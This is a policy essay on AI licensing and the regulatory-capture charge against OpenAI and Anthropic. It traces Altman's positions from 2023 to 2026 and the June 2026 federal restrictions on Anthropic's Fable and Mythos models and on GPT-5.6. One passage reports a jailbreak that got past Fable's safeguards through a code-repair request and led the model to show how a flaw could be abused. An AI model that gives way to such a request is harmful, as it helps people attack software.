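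The European documents don't support Gruber's reading that Altman wanted a law from which "OpenAI and only OpenAI" was exempt. An exemption for general-purpose models would have helped every company that made them, including the open-source developers Altman supposedly feared. If OpenAI had wanted European law to keep those developers out, heavy obligations on all general-purpose models would have suited it better. OpenAI seems to have wanted fewer rules for itself and not to have minded if its rivals got the same.

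California's Senate Bill 1047 was a closer test, because it dealt with the catastrophic risks Altman had raised in Washington. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly all small developers. It did not create a licence. According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, a developer would have to be able to shut its model down, take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. The bill also required safety tests before release. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* reported that the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had already removed a proposed state agency after industry complaints.

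In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of making frontier models safe but argued that the federal government should regulate them. It wrote that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter and that the experts on them work for federal agencies. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mainly objected to who would enforce the rules.

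OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 request to Congress for a federal agency, but OpenAI didn't repeat that request in its letter. It mentioned bills in Congress "to regulate frontier AI models" and gave three examples that it supported. One would back the government's new AI Safety Institute, another would give more researchers access to computing resources, and the third was about AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required the company to pass a test before releasing a model.

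The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his reasons was that the bill spared small developers by covering only the largest models, even though smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, under a different president and chairman than in 2023. The new chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened the hearing by attacking European regulation. He later asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

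Some accounts made Altman's answer to Cruz sound stranger than it was. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised Altman as rejecting proposals for developers to vet their systems before release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the summary in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether OpenAI was planning to stop vetting its own systems. But Cruz had asked about government approval, and had made it easy to reject by calling it heavy-handed. Even so, a licence that depends on passing a test before release is a form of prior approval, and Altman didn't mention that he had proposed such a licence to the Senate two years earlier.

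Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said. He added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. His example of bad policy was Europe, where users waited months for new features because of the long process required before a model could be released. Asked whether the government's standards institute should set standards for AI, he said it could help but wasn't needed.

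*Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) was mostly about data centres, energy and the benefits of AI, with a short passage on safety. Altman also wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during President Trump's time in office. In 2023 he had told Senator Hirono that licensing was meant for when AI approached that level. By his own account, that point was now at most a few years away, but he no longer asked for a licence in his written testimony.

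### Explaining the change

If Altman had wanted regulation to protect OpenAI from competition all along, he should have kept supporting rules that would burden its rivals more than OpenAI. SB 1047 would have partly served that aim, because its duties would have weighed heavily on Meta, which was releasing very large open models that it couldn't recall. But OpenAI opposed the bill, along with many startups and investors. In 2025 Altman promised the senators an open model from OpenAI, and the company released two that August. One can still argue that OpenAI expected SB 1047 to hurt it more than help it, or that competition from Chinese open models pushed it to release its own. But the theory doesn't predict much if both asking for regulation and fighting it count as evidence for it.

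Sincere concern about safety explains Altman's 2023 testimony better than his later position, because someone who thought the danger justified a licence should have welcomed a milder rule, or at least proposed changes that would make it acceptable. His answer to Schatz suggests that he may still have feared the technology but come to fear bad regulation more. Such a change of mind is plausible, but it would be easier to believe if he had explained why his own proposal no longer seemed wise.

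Marcus had vouched for Altman's sincerity in 2023 but no longer believed in it by 2025. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) called Altman "phenomenal at reading the room." He also pointed out that Altman, who had said he had no equity in OpenAI, had held an indirect stake through the startup investor Y Combinator. That weakens the best evidence that Altman had no financial motive, though it doesn't show that the stake influenced what he asked for.

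Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Zvi quoted, had a similar but kinder explanation. He guessed that Altman was trying to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes," which had changed since 2023. This fits both hearings, since Altman took up the senators' idea of an agency in 2023 and, when the chairman wanted to avoid becoming like Europe in 2025, said he didn't want to live there either. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that Altman had mentioned safety dozens of times at the first hearing and hardly at all at the second. But political mood doesn't explain why OpenAI asked lawmakers in Brussels to regulate less, since they were eager to regulate.

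Ordinary corporate self-interest explains more of the record than a plan to crush open source does. OpenAI spoke warmly of a licence that had not been drafted and would apply to models that did not yet exist, but it resisted the AI Act and SB 1047, which had actual texts and would soon have applied to its products. Many companies behave this way without such a plan. Altman later told Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that in 2023 he had thought Congress "was going to do something." If so, suggesting a rule for future models was an easy way to influence the law he expected, whether or not he also believed in the rule.

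## Licensing and the capture charge in 2026

Three years after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system, Congress had not created one. In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless decided who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It used an export-control law against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. Several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). One dispute was over how long the government could examine a new model before its developer shared it with anyone else. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30, according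 to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The final text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models," based on how capable they are at cyber operations. This is a capability threshold, which Altman preferred in 2023, though his examples were biology and persuasion. The tests are classified, so a developer may have to ask officials whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

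All of this was voluntary, and the order added that nothing in that section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stopped officials from reading a licensing power into the section, but it didn't affect any powers they had under other laws, which a later section expressly preserved. Officials had 60 days to set up the voluntary scheme, and after ten days they used one of those older powers.

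### Anthropic's models go offline

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos was Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, and Fable was a public version with heavy safeguards against misuse. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

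In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Another law firm's newsletter, Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, adds that in one case Fable also showed how someone could abuse a flaw, which makes the government look less unreasonable. Officials had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release before they resorted to an order, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

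The legal basis was export control. American companies need a licence to send some kinds of technology abroad, and releasing such technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Before the letter became public, an analysis in Lawfare called this basis "facially plausible."

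Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, was more doubtful. Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet it had restricted every foreign national. It's also unclear that using a chatbot exports anything. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories use a model's answers to copy its abilities. But its rules don't count showing a foreigner finished software as an export of this kind, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the source code from it.

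This matters for the moat argument because Congress had not written these powers with AI models in mind. Nobody had debated a threshold, an exemption for small developers or a deadline for a decision. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export-control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and weren't required to.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. According to Steptoe, Anthropic promised in return to look for weaknesses in its own security, to work with officials on later releases and to report people who used its models maliciously.

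By then OpenAI was in a similar position. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Altman told his staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer," according to the Miami Herald. Exploring ChatGPT's *Washington Clears GPT-5.6* reported that about 20 partners had the model before OpenAI released it to the public in July.

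### Whether this was licensing

Masnick had quoted Dean Ball calling the testing scheme a licensing regime in effect. Ball explained why in *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional after the Fable order. On paper, he wrote, Anthropic had every reason to think it could release the model. The testing scheme was voluntary and didn't exist yet, and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had recently praised OpenAI for making a model of similar ability widely available. Anthropic released its model and lost it within days. Ball concluded that any frontier company now needed "an explicit green light from the government."

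He compared this with drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in law. It must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal. AI companies faced refusal without these protections. After the GPT-5.6 request, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right.

According to Exploring ChatGPT, the administration maintained that OpenAI had not needed approval, and it could point to the plain words of its order. This was formally correct, since no statute or regulation required OpenAI to wait. But refusing the request would have been risky, because it came less than two weeks after the government had shut down the best models of OpenAI's closest competitor.

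Commerce had told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before foreigners could use two named models, so the word "licence" was almost literal in its case. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called this a licence requirement on the public distribution of a model. The country didn't have the kind of licensing regime Altman had described, with a rule that covered a known class of models. Instead, one company was subject to pre-release approval and another to an after-the-fact ban.

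Ball later left the Foundation for American Innovation to build a policy team at OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Readers may want to discount his views on regulation for that reason, though his account of June rests mostly on public events, and he defended Anthropic at greater length than any other company.

The government also sidelined the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that knew most about testing models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, reports that Ball said CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the crisis. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

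Around the same time, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Ben Rossen, a lawyer Zvi quoted, said that if Congress created a commission to license large training runs, the president could therefore fire its leaders for any reason. Hawley had worried in 2023 that industry would capture such an agency. If the president can fire its leaders at will, the agency could also end up serving whichever companies are on good terms with the president.

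### What Altman and Amodei asked for

Altman was in Washington the week of the executive order. He asked Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons. He also asked lawmakers to reject proposals that would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Reuters noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed new models.

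The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* understated OpenAI's proposal when it described the visit as an attempt to keep government review voluntary. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the order, would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI was able to do the work. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

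In 2023 Altman wanted a licensing agency, tests that a model must pass and independent audits. The 2026 version had no licence and weaker tests and audits, since a developer could fail a test and still release the model. This was still more than he had supported in 2025, when he told senators that government standards would be helpful but weren't needed.

Amodei moved the other way, toward stricter rules. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had thought the risks too uncertain for detailed rules, so in 2025 it supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. By June 2026 he thought the dangers had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airliners and proposed that outside experts test them. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological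 weapons, loss of control, or automated research that would speed up the other three.

Anthropic (2026) published a longer framework alongside the essay. The framework was more tentative about the blocking power and offered lawmakers several versions of it. In one, the agency would have to ask a court to stop a release. In another, it could act only on listed violations, such as a missing safety report or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own opinion of a model. The framework also proposed that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standard, whoever made them.

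| | Altman, 2023 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Required | Required once CAISI is ready | Required |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, through a licence | No | Yes, for four kinds of risk |
| Who is covered | Models above a capability threshold | The most capable models, with no figure given | Large developers that train models above a compute threshold |

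Two days after Amodei's essay, the government blocked Anthropic's models. In its statement, the company repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Anthropic could easily have dropped the idea then, but a company on bad terms with the White House also has an obvious interest in replacing an unlimited power with a limited one.

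### Would either proposal build a moat?

Anthropic's exemption addresses the argument about compliance costs better than Altman's did in 2023. A developer would be covered only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup that spent $900 million and earned $400 million would be exempt, however good its model. The exemption is weaker on safety, because such a company could build a model as dangerous as Anthropic's own. Anthropic conceded that lawmakers might later need a threshold based on capabilities, which would bring back the problem of small companies outgrowing their exemption.

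The rule could still help Anthropic against other large companies. Anthropic already publishes many of the reports the framework would require, so a competitor that doesn't would face a bigger new expense. Salop and Scheffman's theory applies equally to large rivals.

OpenAI promised that its plan would not lock "today's industry structure into law." In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found nothing in the plan to guarantee this. OpenAI hadn't defined the threshold or said who would pay for compliance, so audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier.

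Khan's more original objection was about measurement. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop ways of measuring dangerous progress with the developers, using data the developers supplied. Some of these risks had no agreed measure yet, so whoever designed one would largely decide what the law covered. Companies could then capture the regulator in the strict sense without anyone lobbying for a licence. She suggested that government employees do the assessments themselves, since there were only about five frontier developers.

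OpenAI might benefit more from one of its smaller requests than from any of this. It wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that hadn't passed a recognised safety evaluation, and evaluators to judge each system with its safeguards in place. A company that runs its own model can show evaluators its filters and monitoring, but an open-weight developer controls neither once someone else runs the model. The developer could therefore be shut out of government contracts even though its model remained legal.

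Sacks took up the capture charge against the closed laboratories in July, and in August he spoke of a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. That summer Amodei denied that he was protecting his business from competition. Treating the closed laboratories as a single lobby hides a difference between their plans. The charge is stronger against Anthropic's plan if the worry is a government veto, and against OpenAI's if the worry is companies writing their own tests. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act was closer to OpenAI's position. It would require developers to give the government access to their most capable models but would not make them wait for approval, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

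### The antitrust dispute

By September, leaders of the main laboratories were publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. This raised a different competition problem, because companies that agree among themselves to produce less are usually called a cartel. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. OpenAI's June blueprint had made a related request for "legal certainty" for developers that share information about threats and testing methods.

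On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement. American antitrust law generally protects competitors who ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt their rivals, but it does not protect a private agreement to slow down. If the companies had just wanted less competition, lobbying for a licence would have been the legally safer way to get it, but OpenAI was lobbying against one.

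The narrow waiver Amodei wanted might let companies share test results. It's less likely to cover an agreement on when to release a model, where safety and profit are hardest to separate.

### Who was kept out

The June restrictions fell on the companies that a licence was supposed to protect. Anthropic lost its best public model for 18 days, and OpenAI had to delay a general release. Neither restriction appears to have stopped a smaller developer or an open-weight project from releasing anything. As Zvi understood it, an American company whose models were only as good as China's could do "pretty much whatever" it wanted.

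This counts against the simplest version of Techdirt's prediction, but the test was limited. Officials were reacting to two frontier models, and no open-weight developer had a model that capable to release. Size also helped Anthropic, which kept selling its other models while Fable was offline. A startup with only one product might not have survived until Commerce reversed its decision.

Customers had unequal access too. The first customers to regain access to Mythos included major companies, and the government cleared GPT-5.6's first users one at a time. Startups that build products on these models and everyone abroad had to wait. Between late June and the public releases in July, a large American company with approval could use tools that its smaller competitors could not buy.

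Sernau predicted in the Google memo that open-source developers would overtake the leaders, but in late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed ones. The memo was more accurate about how short a lead would be. If Goldstein and Salib are right that catching up is cheap after about six months, an open model as capable as Fable would arrive around the end of 2026. The government would then have to decide whether to restrict a model that nobody can switch off.

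The companies that are catching up also differ from the hobbyists with $100 whom Sernau had in mind. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to train its own models on Claude's answers. If catching up is cheap partly because rivals can learn from the leader's outputs, then limiting a model's release to 20 approved partners also slows those rivals. A government that restricts access for security reasons could therefore lengthen OpenAI's lead, even while reducing its sales.
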